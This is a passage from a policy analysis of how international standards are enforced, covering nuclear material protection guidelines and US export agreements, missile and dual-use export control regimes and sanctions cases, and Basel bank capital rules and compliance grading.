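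The United States achieved this without carrying out its main threats. A threat that works places little burden on the state that makes it, so the free-rider problem hardly applies to a large state that wants to block a rule. The rule's supporters had no similar penalty ready for states that voted to delay.

They can still act in their own ports. The EU already charges ships for emissions on voyages to and from its harbours, whatever flag they fly, and Britain has similar rules. German shipowners had wanted a global standard partly because these charges put them at a disadvantage, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt*. But the law that DiBella cited also covers foreign governments' own rules. Her agency can restrict sailings or impose fees when such rules harm American trade (Pribyl and Amy, 2026, *A New Front in Shipping's Climate Battle*),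 so it could target the European charges next.

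## Security of nuclear material: voluntary guidelines written into bilateral agreements

Nuclear suppliers apply an international standard to their exports, whereas aviation regulators and port inspectors apply standards to aircraft and ships arriving from abroad. A country that wants American reactor fuel must promise to guard it about as well as international guidelines recommend, even though the guidelines are voluntary. The main fear is theft. Highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 percent uranium-235, is the easiest material for a terrorist group to turn into a crude bomb. Sabotage of a reactor or fuel store could also spread radiation across borders.

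The guidelines are the IAEA's *Nuclear Security Recommendations on Physical Protection of Nuclear Material and Nuclear Facilities* (2011), usually called INFCIRC/225 after their document number. They are separate from the IAEA's better-known inspections, which check whether a government is diverting material to weapons but not whether the building that holds it is secure.

### What the guidelines recommend

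Under INFCIRC/225, a government should assess who might attack its nuclear sites, pass suitable laws and give a regulator the job of checking operators. Operators should have barriers, sensors, alarms, procedures for tracking material, and trained guards with a response force behind them. How much protection a site needs depends on how useful its material would be to a bomb-maker. GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2011), a review by the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives these thresholds for material that has not been in a reactor:

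| Material | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or uranium-233 | 2 kg or more | 500 g to 2 kg | 15 g to 500 g |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 20% or more | 5 kg or more | 1 to 5 kg | 15 g to 1 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to 10–20% | none | 10 kg or more | 1 to 10 kg |
| Uranium-235, enriched to less than 10% | none | none | 10 kg or more |

Category III material needs only a room or building with controlled access. Category II material belongs inside a fenced and alarmed area. Category I material belongs in another secure area inside the fenced one, such as a vault.

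The uranium weights refer only to uranium-235. A research reactor with 6 kg of uranium enriched to 90 percent holds 5.4 kg of uranium-235, which puts the fuel in Category I. If the operator switches to fuel enriched to just under 20 percent, the same 5.4 kg of uranium-235 falls into Category III. This is why the United States has spent years helping foreign reactors switch to the less enriched fuel.

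Used fuel can drop one category while it is radioactive enough to injure a thief. The threshold is 1 gray per hour at one metre, which could give an unshielded person a fatal dose within several hours. The radiation fades over years, so old fuel can move back up a category and need stronger protection than when it left the reactor.

INFCIRC/225 creates no legal duties and makes physical protection entirely the responsibility of the government concerned. The IAEA sends experts to assess a country's nuclear security only if the country invites them. By the end of 2010 it had completed 49 such missions in about 30 countries.

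### From agreement to remedy

The guidelines become binding when a supplier writes them into a contract or treaty with a buyer. *Developments in the IAEA's Nuclear Security Series and Physical Protection Guidance Document*, a paper on the Australian foreign ministry's website, notes that some bilateral agreements prescribe INFCIRC/225 for the material they cover. Australia, a large uranium exporter, uses such agreements. Under the voluntary guidelines of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, a forum of 48 exporting states, a supplier should also agree on levels of protection with its customer. The American system, which is the best documented, has four steps.

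The United States generally needs a nuclear cooperation agreement with a country before it can export reactors or significant amounts of fuel there. Since 1978, the Atomic Energy Act has required the partner to guarantee adequate physical security for the material. GAO reviewed all 27 agreements in force in 2011 and found this guarantee in all but three, which dated from before 1978. Most also let either side request consultations on whether the protection is adequate.

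Each export then needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). *Physical security standards*, the NRC's rule in the online Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), requires protection "at least comparable" to the fifth revision of INFCIRC/225. Under the rest of the rule, reproduced on the legal website FindLaw, the commission relies on written assurances from the buyer's government and on information from visits. It judges the country as a whole and keeps that judgment under review.

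Since 1974, teams from the Department of Energy, the NRC and the State Department have visited foreign sites that hold American material, mostly research reactors with highly enriched uranium. A team discusses the country's rules with its officials, inspects the site and briefs the government on any weaknesses. The agencies aim to visit every country with Category I material at least once every five years.

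If a site falls short, the United States first presses the government to fix it. At one site, a team recommended perimeter fences with sensors between them, video cameras and vehicle barriers. GAO's auditors later saw a 12-foot fence under construction there and an armed guard outside the building. American officials expect rich countries to pay for such work, and they offer other countries money and equipment. They may also take the material away. By 2011 they had removed more than 1,240 kg of highly enriched uranium from 23 countries and Taiwan.

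The United States can also refuse the next licence, its main penalty for poor security. It has a right to demand its material back, but the Act requires agreements to include that right only for cases where the partner explodes a nuclear device or ends its IAEA safeguards. The United States had never used this right.

The licensing rule also determines when a new version of the guidelines takes effect for American exports. The Department of Energy's National Nuclear Security Administration led the five-year effort that produced the 2011 revision, according to its *IAEA Information Circular 225 Revision 5* (2012), so the main enforcer also did much to write the standard. The IAEA is now revising it again, and the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Strengthening IAEA Recommendations* (2026) urges governments to include lessons from other industries. Under American law, a regulation that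 cites a standard applies only the edition it names, so the NRC would have to amend its rule before a sixth revision applied. The amendment would also affect past exports, because the NRC expects partners to protect the material they have already received according to the edition its rule currently cites.

### What the auditors found in 2011

From 1994 through 2010, American teams made 55 visits. Sites met the guidelines on 27 of them and fell short on 21. The results of the other seven are unknown because the team could not assess the site or the agencies had lost the paperwork. GAO's summary that countries met the guidelines about half the time is correct, since they did so on 49 percent of all visits and 56 percent of those with a known result. But because the agencies did not choose sites at random and visited some more than once, this does not show that half of all sites were insecure.

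The gaps in coverage are more worrying than the failure rate. GAO identified 12 facilities that had received Category I amounts of American highly enriched uranium and had never been visited, plus four more that still held Category I material. It estimated that 21 countries had held such material at some point since 1987 without being visited every five years, and that only two had been visited on schedule. After 13 of the 21 failed visits, the teams took at least five years to return.

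The agencies also had no full list of where the material was. When Congress asked in 1992 for an account of exported highly enriched uranium, the agencies could verify the location of only 1,160 kg of an estimated 17,500 kg, or about 7 percent. Department of Energy officials told GAO that the best measure of success was that nobody had stolen American material from a foreign site since the 1970s, when thieves took two rods of low-enriched fuel. But without a full inventory, it is less certain that anyone would notice a theft, so the lack of known thefts is weaker evidence that the material was secure.

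None of the 27 agreements gave the United States a right to enter a site and check its security. GAO recommended that the State Department seek such rights in new agreements, and that Congress consider requiring them if the department did not.

### The agencies' reply, and what changed

The State Department, the Department of Energy and the NRC disagreed with most of this. They considered access rights unnecessary and thought demanding them could damage sensitive relationships. The State Department added that partners had admitted American teams to every site the teams had asked to see, and that tougher terms would cost the American nuclear industry sales. The Department of Energy and the NRC warned that partners might demand access to American sites in return.

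GAO conceded that last point and changed its recommendation accordingly. The claim about lost sales is plausible, but the State Department gave GAO no evidence for it. The record of access is weaker evidence than it looks, because diplomats can avoid refusals by not asking. India had accepted consultation visits at two planned reprocessing plants, so at least one partner was willing to accept more than the standard terms required.

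The agencies improved the parts of the system they controlled, adopting a formal method for choosing sites in 2012 and completing a first inventory of exported highly enriched uranium in 2013. GAO's follow-up review, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2015), covers 43 sites that teams had assessed since April 2009. It lists 32 that met the guidelines on the first visit and 13 that did not. GAO does not explain why these add up to 45, but either total gives a pass rate of just over 70 percent. This is probably a real improvement, though the earlier figure counted visits and this one counts sites.

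Some countries had paid for major upgrades themselves to meet the NRC's licensing requirements, the clearest sign that the licence works as leverage. But eleven sites holding more than 3,500 kg of American highly enriched uranium had gone at least 20 years without a visit, and some countries had refused to let American officials in. GAO recommended visits to the eleven sites and later marked the recommendation as implemented. To explain this, GAO cited work that the Department of Energy finished in September 2014, a year before the recommendation, so it is poor evidence that anyone has since visited all eleven.

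The State Department told GAO in August 2015 that it had not sought access rights because it did not believe partners would agree to them. GAO found no such rights in the agreements that had come into force since its first review, and Congress had not acted on the issue by September 2016.

The Atomic Energy Act still requires only a promise of adequate protection, so negotiators of newer agreements have had no legal duty to ask for more. The United States signed an agreement with Thailand in January 2025. In November 2025 it announced that it had finished negotiating one with Saudi Arabia, and in February 2026 one with Armenia. Public debate over the Saudi agreement has centred on whether the kingdom may enrich uranium and how thoroughly the IAEA will inspect it. The physical security of its sites has received much less attention.

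### Where the method falls short

A supplier can impose conditions only on countries that buy from it. Russia and the United States hold most of the world's highly enriched uranium, much of it in weapons programmes that INFCIRC/225 does not cover. The United States could not use export licences to improve security in Russia, so it paid for upgrades there until Russia cut back the cooperation in December 2014. At one site, the Americans had finished three of eleven planned buildings, and Russia took over the other eight without committing to the original plan or timetable.

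The United States also has much less leverage once the material has arrived and the buyer wants nothing more. An airline needs landing rights every day, but a research reactor may need one shipment of fuel and then keep it for decades. GAO found two cases since 2000 in which a country applied for highly enriched uranium and an American team then visited the site, and a third in which an expected increase in plutonium prompted a visit. Power reactors need new fuel every year or two, so a supplier keeps more influence over them, but their low-enriched fuel is much less useful to a bomb-maker.

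American sites face no comparable pressure from buyers. In July 2012 three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, cut through the fences at the Y-12 complex in Tennessee and reached the outer wall of a building that stored highly enriched uranium. The civilian guidelines did not apply to Y-12 because it is a weapons site, but the break-in showed that the United States, the main enforcer of those guidelines, had serious security problems at home. In 2013 the United States invited an IAEA team to review security at a civilian research reactor in Maryland.

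A buyer that dislikes American terms may also find another supplier. Russia exports more reactors than any other country, and Saudi Arabia has considered Chinese, Russian, French and South Korean suppliers as well as American ones. Competition probably does little to weaken the basic standard, because Russia and China both belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, fences and guards cost little compared with a reactor, and a government has its own reasons to protect dangerous material on its territory. The greater risk is that competition discourages suppliers from checking whether buyers follow the guidelines. A buyer can easily promise to follow them, but letting foreign officials inspect its sites is a real concession, as the State Department argued when it opposed asking for access. A supplier that never asks for inspections therefore has an advantage over one that does.

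### What the amended convention made binding

The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material binds all states that join it, not only those that buy nuclear exports. When it took effect in 1987, its protection rules mainly covered material in international transport. An amendment that took effect in May 2016 extended them to nuclear facilities and to civilian material in domestic use and storage. More than 130 states have accepted the amendment, including the United States, Russia, China and Pakistan.

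Each of these states must now have a physical protection regime backed by laws and a regulator, criminalize theft and sabotage, and cooperate in recovering stolen material. These duties apply to suppliers as well as customers and do not lapse when a fuel contract ends.

The amendment is much less precise than a bilateral agreement that cites INFCIRC/225. It lists twelve basic principles, such as defence in depth and protection in proportion to the risk, which states must apply "insofar as is reasonable and practicable". It does not oblige them to follow the IAEA's detailed recommendations. The parties report their laws to the IAEA and hold review conferences, but the treaty has no inspectors and sets no penalties. A party that guards its uranium poorly may be in breach, but the other parties have no right to inspect the site.

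## Missile and dual-use exports: voluntary guidelines backed by one state's sanctions

No treaty bars states in general from building or selling long-range missiles. The closest thing to an international standard is the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), an informal arrangement that the G7 governments announced in April 1987 to slow the spread of missiles able to carry nuclear weapons. It now has 35 members and also covers drones and delivery systems for chemical and biological weapons. Like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, it works by restraining sellers. Its members set no penalty for breaking its guidelines, but American law has provided one since 1990, aimed mainly at sellers in countries outside the regime.

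### What the guidelines ask of exporters

The guidelines sort exports into two categories. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km, along with their main parts, such as engines and guidance sets. A crude nuclear warhead weighs roughly 500 kg, and 300 km is about the range a missile needs to be useful in a small theatre of war. Governments should apply a "strong presumption to deny" Category I exports. They may approve one on rare occasions, with binding assurances from the buyer's government, but should never allow the export of factories for making Category I items. Category II covers less sensitive parts, materials and dual-use equipment, plus complete systems that reach 300 km with a smaller payload. Governments have more freedom to approve these.

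A missile can fly further with a lighter warhead, so the seller's description doesn't determine its category. A missile advertised as carrying 800 kg for 280 km belongs in Category I if it could carry 500 kg for 300 km. The same test applies to space rockets, because they use much the same engines, stages and guidance as long-range missiles.

According to the MTCR website, the regime has no compliance or verification provisions. Members who doubt each other's exports discuss the matter bilaterally. The regime has no secretariat, and the French foreign ministry circulates its papers. Members decide by consensus, including on who may join, but the guidelines leave each export decision to the "sole and sovereign judgement" of the exporting government.

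The strongest obligation among members is the "no-undercut" practice. Suppose Germany refuses to sell a guidance component to a foreign rocket maker. If the buyer can get the same part from Italy, the German company has lost an order and the refusal has prevented nothing. Germany therefore reports the refusal, and Italy must consult Germany before selling the same or a similar item to that buyer. Italy can still make the sale after consulting. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile Technology FAQs* explains that the rule does not cover refusals of unlisted items, although many governments take those into account.

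This does nothing about sellers outside the regime. Brockmann, Bromley and Héau (2022), in *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Crossroads*, count 13 states that exported newly built missiles with ranges above 280 km between 1987 and 2021. Only eight are members, and the suppliers outside the regime include China, Iran, Israel and North Korea.

### The American sanctions law

Congress passed the missile sanctions law in November 1990. Under the U.S. Code's *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, it applies when the president determines that a foreign company or agency knowingly traded in items on the MTCR list and so contributed to a missile programme in a country that does not follow the guidelines. The penalties depend on what was sold:

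- For Category II items, the seller loses missile-related US government contracts and export licences for two years.
- For Category I items, it loses all US government contracts, and all licences for American military goods, for at least two years.
- If the sale substantially contributed to such a missile programme, the United States also bans imports of the seller's products for at least two years.

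Buyers can face sanctions as well, because the definition of trading includes receiving the goods.

The law exempts sales to users in the country of an "MTCR adherent", and sales that an adherent has authorised under its own laws, unless the exporter got the authorisation by fraud. An adherent is a member or a country that has agreed with the United States to apply the guidelines. If an adherent is already prosecuting the seller, the United States can also withhold sanctions, provided it is satisfied with the prosecution. Joining the regime therefore gives a country's exporters considerable protection from American sanctions. Congress narrowed that protection in 1999, amid reports that Russian organisations were helping Iran to build missiles.

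A president can waive the sanctions if the waiver is essential to national security, after giving Congress 45 working days' notice and a report explaining why. A second waiver covers essential goods that only one supplier can provide in time. Sanctions require a presidential determination, and the law sets no deadline for making one, so an administration that doesn't want to punish a sale can avoid doing so without a waiver by continuing to study the evidence.

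### Russia's rocket engines for India

In January 1991 Glavkosmos, the Soviet space programme's trading arm, agreed to sell India's space agency two cryogenic rocket engines and the technology to make more. American newspapers valued the deal at about $250 million. Cryogenic engines burn liquid hydrogen with liquid oxygen, and India wanted them for the upper stage of a rocket that could launch communications satellites.

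The United States objected that the sale was a Category I transfer, and in May 1992 it imposed two-year sanctions on Glavkosmos and the Indian agency. Neither cancelled the contract. Glavkosmos had little American business to lose, and Russia, which had inherited the deal, needed the money.

In 1993 the Clinton administration threatened to extend sanctions to other Russian space companies and offered Russia a share of the Western market for satellite launches, from which American restrictions had largely excluded it. In July Russia agreed to deliver engines to India without the production technology. In September the United States and Russia signed an agreement allowing Russia up to eight commercial launches to high orbit by the end of 2000, with limits on how far it could undercut Western prices. Russia also promised to follow the MTCR guidelines and joined the plan for what became the International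 Space Station. NASA later agreed to pay $400 million for joint work, much of it on the Russian station Mir. Russia joined the MTCR in 1995.

Accounts differ on why Russia gave way. Some credit the threat of sanctions on the wider industry, which would have shut it out of its most promising market. Others stress the money, or Boris Yeltsin's need for Western support during his conflict with the Russian parliament. Sanctions alone failed for fourteen months, and Russia gave way once the United States had offered a large reward for compliance. But the reward and the threat of wider sanctions concerned the same market and arrived together, so nobody can say which would have worked alone.

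Historians also dispute whether the sale was dangerous. Liquid hydrogen boils at about −253°C, so crews cannot keep a missile fuelled with it for long, and the engine would have been poorly suited to a weapon. Many Indians concluded that the United States was protecting its own launch industry, especially since American and European companies had bid for the same contract. The United States replied that the guidelines cover space rockets regardless of purpose, and that exempting friendly programmes would leave little of the rule. India's later long-range missiles use solid fuel, which supports the view that the engine technology had little military value.

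India received seven engines under the revised contract and first flew its rocket with one of them in 2001. It did not succeed with an engine of its own until January 2014. The settlement delayed the spread of the technology by years but left India with a long grievance. Brockmann and colleagues note that restrictions on space technology also helped keep India from applying to join the MTCR in the 1990s. India joined in 2016, apparently hoping for easier access to technology and a stronger case for joining the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Membership also gave it a veto over any Chinese application.

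The United States had brought Russia, an exporter, under the guidelines, but in doing so gave it a permanent veto over their future. Brockmann and colleagues report that Russia has refused every EU or NATO applicant since Bulgaria joined in 2004, although at least nine more EU members have applied.

### China's missiles for Pakistan

The M-11 is a Chinese ballistic missile that, according to its makers, could carry 800 kg about 280 km. China maintained that this kept it below the MTCR threshold. American officials pointed out that it could carry 500 kg further than 300 km.

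The United States first imposed sanctions over the M-11 missile in June 1991, on two Chinese companies that had supplied M-11 technology to Pakistan. The sanctions blocked some exports of satellites and fast computers to China. Early in 1992 China promised in writing to observe the guidelines, and the United States waived the sanctions that March.

The promise was soon in doubt. In September 1992 President George H. W. Bush approved the sale of 150 F-16 fighters to Taiwan. China protested, and American intelligence agencies came to believe that M-11s had reached Pakistan by the end of that year. In August 1993 the Clinton administration imposed new sanctions, but only for Category II items. It said it had proof that M-11 parts had reached Pakistan, but not that complete missiles had.

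A finding that China had exported complete missiles would have led to sanctions that did much more economic damage. In 1991 Congress had widened the definition of "person" for non-market economies outside the former Warsaw Pact, as recorded in the U.S. Code's *Authority relating to MTCR adherents*. For China, the term covered all government activities relating to missiles or affecting the production of electronics, space equipment and military aircraft. Category I sanctions, possibly with an import ban, could have hit a large part of Chinese industry and the American companies that dealt with it. The wider definition made the threat more frightening but harder to carry out. Even the lighter 1993 penalties held up satellite sales worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and American satellite makers lobbied for their removal.

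In a second bargain with the United States in October 1994, China promised not to export ground-to-ground missiles "inherently capable" of carrying 500 kg for 300 km, which settled the argument about the M-11's advertised range. The United States lifted the sanctions the next month.

American intelligence agencies stated publicly in 1999 that Pakistan had M-11s from China. In November 2000 the administration formally determined that Chinese entities had supplied Pakistan with both Category I and Category II items. It waived the sanctions on China the same day in return for a third promise, that China would not help any country develop ballistic missiles able to deliver nuclear weapons and would publish its own list of controlled exports. The United States also agreed to resume processing licences for satellite launches in China. It sanctioned the Pakistani buyers, who had less to offer in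 return. Within a year Washington had penalised another Chinese company over sales to Pakistan. China published its export control list in August 2002.

China arguably traded the same promise for concessions three times. The United States removed a penalty in return for each pledge and had to start again when transfers continued. By the time of the 1994 promise, Pakistan probably already had its missiles, so China lost little by giving up further sales.

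The political scientist Evan Medeiros takes a more favourable view in *Reluctant Restraint* (2007), arguing that sustained American pressure did much to widen China's commitments. The pledges did become more specific, and by 2000 the disputes concerned parts and technical help more than complete missiles. Brockmann and colleagues note that China became more favourable to the MTCR after American pressure and sanctions, but they also emphasise its growing integration into world trade, which gave it its own reasons to have respectable export controls. China applied to join the regime in 2004, but members including the United States have opposed its application, citing weak controls on missile exports.

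Both Russia and China wanted access to the satellite launch market, but the American bargain with Russia was easier to enforce. Russia was selling bulky engines and production technology under a public contract, and it stood to lose continuing launches and station payments. China's transfers were secret and could consist of engineers and drawings. China also had a strategic interest in arming Pakistan against India, which mattered more to it than any launch quota.

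### Drones and the American exception

The United States has also loosened its reading of the guidelines, first for its allies. When South Korea joined the MTCR in 2001, the United States held it to the 300 km and 500 kg limits, but it relaxed them in stages from 2012 and dropped them in 2021. That year it also agreed to supply Australia with Tomahawk cruise missiles, which can carry a 500 kg payload over 1,000 km. China objected to the Australian deal. Brockmann and colleagues found no MTCR member that had publicly questioned either decision.

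The Reaper, the standard large American armed drone, easily exceeds the Category I threshold. The United States has exported Category I drones to allies such as Britain, France, Germany and Italy, but some other buyers struggled to get them, and American manufacturers complained that China was taking the rest of the market. Starting in 2017, the United States asked the other members to move slower drones into Category II. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Proposed Missile Technology Control Regime Changes* (2025), American officials repeatedly revised the proposal to meet objections. It stalled, mainly because Russia opposed it.

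On 24 July 2020 the Trump administration announced that it would treat selected Category I drones as Category II if they could not fly faster than 800 km/h. The speed limit separates a Reaper, which flies at under 500 km/h, from most cruise missiles. The change followed years of lobbying by weapons manufacturers (Kimball, 2020, *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules*). Some members of Congress and arms control experts criticised it, but foreign governments said little. The Biden administration kept the policy and in January 2025 issued a memorandum that also eased exports of missile technology to allies.

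In September 2025 the second Trump administration went further and began reviewing exports of military drones as it reviews those of fighter jets, which the MTCR does not cover. Reuters (2025) named the United Arab Emirates and Eastern European countries as likely buyers. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) cites a report that the change would make it possible for Saudi Arabia to buy more than 100 Reapers. An American official said the aim was to avoid ceding the market to Türkiye and China. Türkiye has been an MTCR member since 1997, so the complaint that only non-members were winning sales did not fully apply to it.

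Two later rules from the US Commerce Department eased exports of smaller civilian drones. The second took effect in August 2026, and Mondaq's *Critical Updates To Certain U.S. Export Controls For UAVs* reports that it kept the missile controls on any drone able to carry 500 kg for 300 km.

The case for the American change is reasonable. Reapers are slow, and buyers use them mostly for surveillance and conventional strikes. The Congressional Research Service cites two RAND reports that played down the risk of governments turning such drones into cruise missiles. The guidelines also leave export decisions to each government, so the United States could claim to be acting within them. But an order for more than 100 drones is difficult to reconcile with approval "on rare occasions".

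The larger concern is that relaxing the rules for drones could later justify relaxing them for conventionally armed missiles, as Vann Van Diepen, a former State Department official, warned in 2018. The Biden memorandum of 2025 took a step in that direction for allies, and some analysts want further relaxation. *A Marie Kondo Moment for MTCR*, from the Washington research centre CSIS, calls the 2025 change modest and argues that spreading American missiles to selected partners is part of the solution to today's threats.

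The foreign response was muted because many MTCR members are American allies, and some want to buy the drones. The regime also has no procedure for censuring a member, and no other government has a sanctions law with comparable reach. The 1990 law applies only to foreigners and still defines a missile by the MTCR's list, which the American policy did not change. As written, the law could therefore still bring American sanctions on a company from outside the regime that sold Saudi Arabia an equivalent drone.

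### Wassenaar and the controls outside it

The Wassenaar Arrangement covers a much wider range of goods than the MTCR, including electronics, lasers and machine tools, and it binds its 42 members more loosely. Members tell each other when they refuse certain exports and when they approve a sale that another member has refused, but they need not consult before approving it. Experts update the control list each year. Because the list is shared, companies can expect similar rules in Japan and Germany, and no member's exporters lose sales because their government alone controls an item.

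Consensus was slow even before 2022, because experts had to agree on technical thresholds for fast-changing products. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, other members accused it of blocking updates for political reasons. Russia had an obvious motive, since Western governments had used the export control lists to decide what to stop selling it, and each new entry was likely to become another item it couldn't buy. Members still agreed on some minor changes, but important additions covering semiconductors and quantum computers stalled.

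Like-minded governments then put the blocked items into their national laws, Spain in 2023 and France, Britain, Canada and the United States in 2024. Several adopted the same detailed threshold for quantum computers, starting at 34 working qubits (the basic units of such a machine) with very low error rates. The matching numbers are strong evidence of coordination, although the governments did not publish the technical reasoning behind them. Other new controls covered the cooling systems that many quantum computers need and equipment for making advanced chips.

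The American rule of September 2024 also gave other governments a reason to adopt equivalent controls, by letting exporters send many of the newly controlled items without a licence to countries that have done so. Exports to other countries involve more paperwork and may be refused. This resembles the supplier conditions on reactor fuel, except that the United States asks the other government for a matching export law.

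Russian obstruction only partly explains the semiconductor controls. The United States restricted sales of chip-making equipment and advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, then pressed Japan and the Netherlands, home to the other leading equipment makers, to follow, which both did in 2023. Wassenaar would have been a poor forum for controls aimed at China even without a Russian veto, because its founding document states that it is not directed against any state or group of states.

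Acting outside Wassenaar let governments control new technologies within months and kept Russia out of the discussions. A small group was nearly enough for chip-making equipment because companies in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands make most of the advanced machines. Quantum technology is harder to control this way because useful research and components are spread across more countries, and nobody yet knows which designs will matter most.

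The national controls took effect on different dates and had different exceptions, so a company with factories in several countries had to check each set of rules. They also made export control look more like a bloc policy. In December 2021 China had narrowly won UN General Assembly approval for a resolution criticising "undue restrictions" on exports to developing countries, and selective agreements among Western allies made that complaint easier to repeat. China also retaliated in July 2023, weeks before the Dutch rules took effect, by announcing export licensing for gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, of which it is the main producer.

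The greatest loss may be among countries outside the export control regimes. Many of their governments copy the European Union's list instead of writing their own, and that list traditionally followed what the regimes had agreed. In September 2025 the European Commission added many of the items blocked in Wassenaar, which gives those governments a common text to copy again. They may be less willing to copy the new entries because these come from a group of allies and lack the agreement of all Wassenaar's members.

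## Bank capital: what happens when the strongest members do not comply

The United States loosened its reading of the missile guidelines largely on its own. In banking, several major powers have delayed or weakened a standard they wrote together, and some have cited the others' delays as their reason.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets the standard for bank capital. The central bank governors of a group of rich countries created the committee in 1974, after the German bank Herstatt failed and left foreign banks with losses. According to *International organizations*, a page by the Polish financial regulator KNF, the committee has 45 members from 28 jurisdictions, all central banks or bank supervisors. The members agree on minimum rules and then write them into national rules. Under the committee's charter, its decisions "do not have legal force", and it relies on its members'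 commitments.

The Committee's best-known rules concern capital, which is roughly the money that shareholders have put into a bank plus the profits it has kept. Losses use up capital before they reach depositors. A capital ratio divides a bank's capital by its risk-weighted assets, which count safer loans at less than their full value. A bank that has lent $60 million to companies, weighted at 100 percent, and $40 million in mortgages, weighted at 50 percent, has risk-weighted assets of $80 million. With $8 million of capital, its ratio is 10 percent. If it then loses $2 million on its company loans, capital falls to $6 million and risk-weighted assets to $78 million, and the ratio drops to 7.7 percent.

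Capital makes a bank safer, but it costs more than deposits. If shareholders expect a 12 percent return and depositors accept 3 percent, replacing $4 of deposits with $4 of capital adds 36 cents a year to the cost of a $100 loan. Banks compete for large international loans on margins not much bigger than that. If one government raises its capital requirement and others don't, its banks therefore risk losing business to foreign banks.

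### The threat from London and New York

In the early 1980s several Latin American governments could not repay American banks, and the Reagan administration asked Congress for more money for the IMF. Congress agreed but demanded higher capital requirements in return. According to the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, American banks objected that they would fall further behind foreign rivals, especially Japanese ones, so Congress linked the higher requirements to an international agreement. Japanese banks accounted for more than a third of international lending at the time.

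Talks in the Basel Committee moved slowly because each country defined capital differently. In January 1987 the United States and Britain announced a common standard. They controlled entry to New York and London, the two financial centres that large international banks most needed. Japanese banks that wanted to grow there now faced a rule that Japan had not helped to write.

Japan negotiated with both governments that year and won a valuable concession that let its banks count 45 percent of the unrealised gains on their shareholdings as capital. The Committee published a draft of the Basel Accord in December 1987, and the governors approved the Accord in July 1988. The Accord set a minimum capital ratio of 8 percent, and more than 100 countries later adopted it.

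The Accord's stated aims were a sounder banking system and less "competitive inequality" between banks from different countries. On this account, every government wanted safer banks but feared acting alone, so a common rule left all of them better off. *Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors 1998) rejects that account, arguing that American politicians were solving a domestic problem and that the agreement deliberately shifted wealth between countries. Agreement came only after the United States had used its financial market power to rule out the status quo.

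The pressure worked under both readings, but they differ on whether Japan gained from giving in. The economist John Wagster found in a 1996 article in the *Journal of Finance* that shareholders in Japanese banks gained about 32 percent across 18 pieces of news about the Accord. This suggests that any plan to disadvantage Japanese banks failed, perhaps because of the concession on shareholdings. The finding is weaker evidence of what the Americans intended, and the boom in Japanese shares makes the estimate uncertain.

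In 1991 the United States introduced a formal test for foreign banks seeking to enter its market. That July, regulators in several countries closed the Bank of Credit and Commerce International, which had hidden huge frauds by dividing its business between Luxembourg, the Cayman Islands and other places so that no supervisor saw all of it. In December Congress passed the Foreign Bank Supervision Enhancement Act, which requires a foreign bank to get approval from the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, before opening an American branch. The Fed considers whether the home supervisor oversees the bank's worldwide business and checks the bank's capital against the Basel standard.

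The law gave other governments a reason to improve their supervision. No mainland Chinese bank won approval for a new branch under the law until 2007, when the Fed accepted that China was working towards the required standard. The Fed first found that China fully supervised one of its banks, ICBC, in 2012, which allowed ICBC to buy a small American bank. China had also been reforming its banks for its own reasons, so the law probably influenced the pace of reform more than the decision to reform.

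### Grades without penalties

After the 2008 financial crisis, the Committee agreed on stricter rules, called Basel III. The minimum for common equity, the best-quality capital, rose from 2 to 4.5 percent of risk-weighted assets, with a further buffer of 2.5 percent. In 2012 the Committee began to grade its members. Assessors from other countries compare a member's written rules with the Basel text, but they do not test how strictly supervisors apply those rules. They mark each part compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant (National Law Review, *Basel Publishes Assessment Reports for the European Union and United States*, 2014). They then give an overall grade.

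In a preliminary report, the Committee found the EU's draft rules materially non-compliant in two important respects, which could have given European banks an unfair advantage. Fox Business' *Basel slams EU implementation of bank capital rules* described the report as unusually blunt and said it had upset officials in Brussels.

In December 2014, the Basel Committee's full assessment, *Regulatory Consistency Assessment Programme (RCAP)*, rated eight of the EU's 14 components compliant and four largely compliant. The rules that let banks estimate credit risk with their own models were materially non-compliant. The derivatives component was non-compliant because, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow, the EU had exempted many contracts from a charge for the risk that the other party's credit worsens. The EU's overall grade was materially non-compliant. *The European Union is the global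 laggard on Basel III*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, noted that no other jurisdiction assessed by then had received that grade.

The United States was largely compliant overall but materially non-compliant on two components. The World Economic Forum's *Why Europe should comply with new banking rules* (2014) attributes the non-compliance to the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which stops bank regulations from referring to credit ratings. American regulators could not fix that without Congress.

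No member restricted European banks after the grade. The Basel Committee's *Assessment of Basel capital regulations in the European Union* welcomed the EU's commitment to move closer to the standard. The EU tightened many rules over the next decade, but it kept the exemption for derivatives. In 2019 it also widened a capital discount for loans to smaller companies, although the assessors had objected to the discount. Both measures helped European businesses borrow or manage risk cheaply, and a poor grade from other supervisors did not persuade legislators to give them up.

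### The deadline of January 2023

Committee members agreed the last part of Basel III in December 2017. One of its main elements is the output floor, which limits how much a bank can reduce its capital requirement by using its own models. If the standard formula puts a bank's risk-weighted assets at $100 million and the bank's models put them at $60 million, the floor, once fully in force, makes the bank use at least $72.5 million. Its capital requirement, at 8 percent of that figure, is then $5.8 million instead of $4.8 million. The floor and new rules on trading losses, known as the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book (FRTB), were both due to start in January 2022, but members moved the date to January 2023 because of the pandemic.

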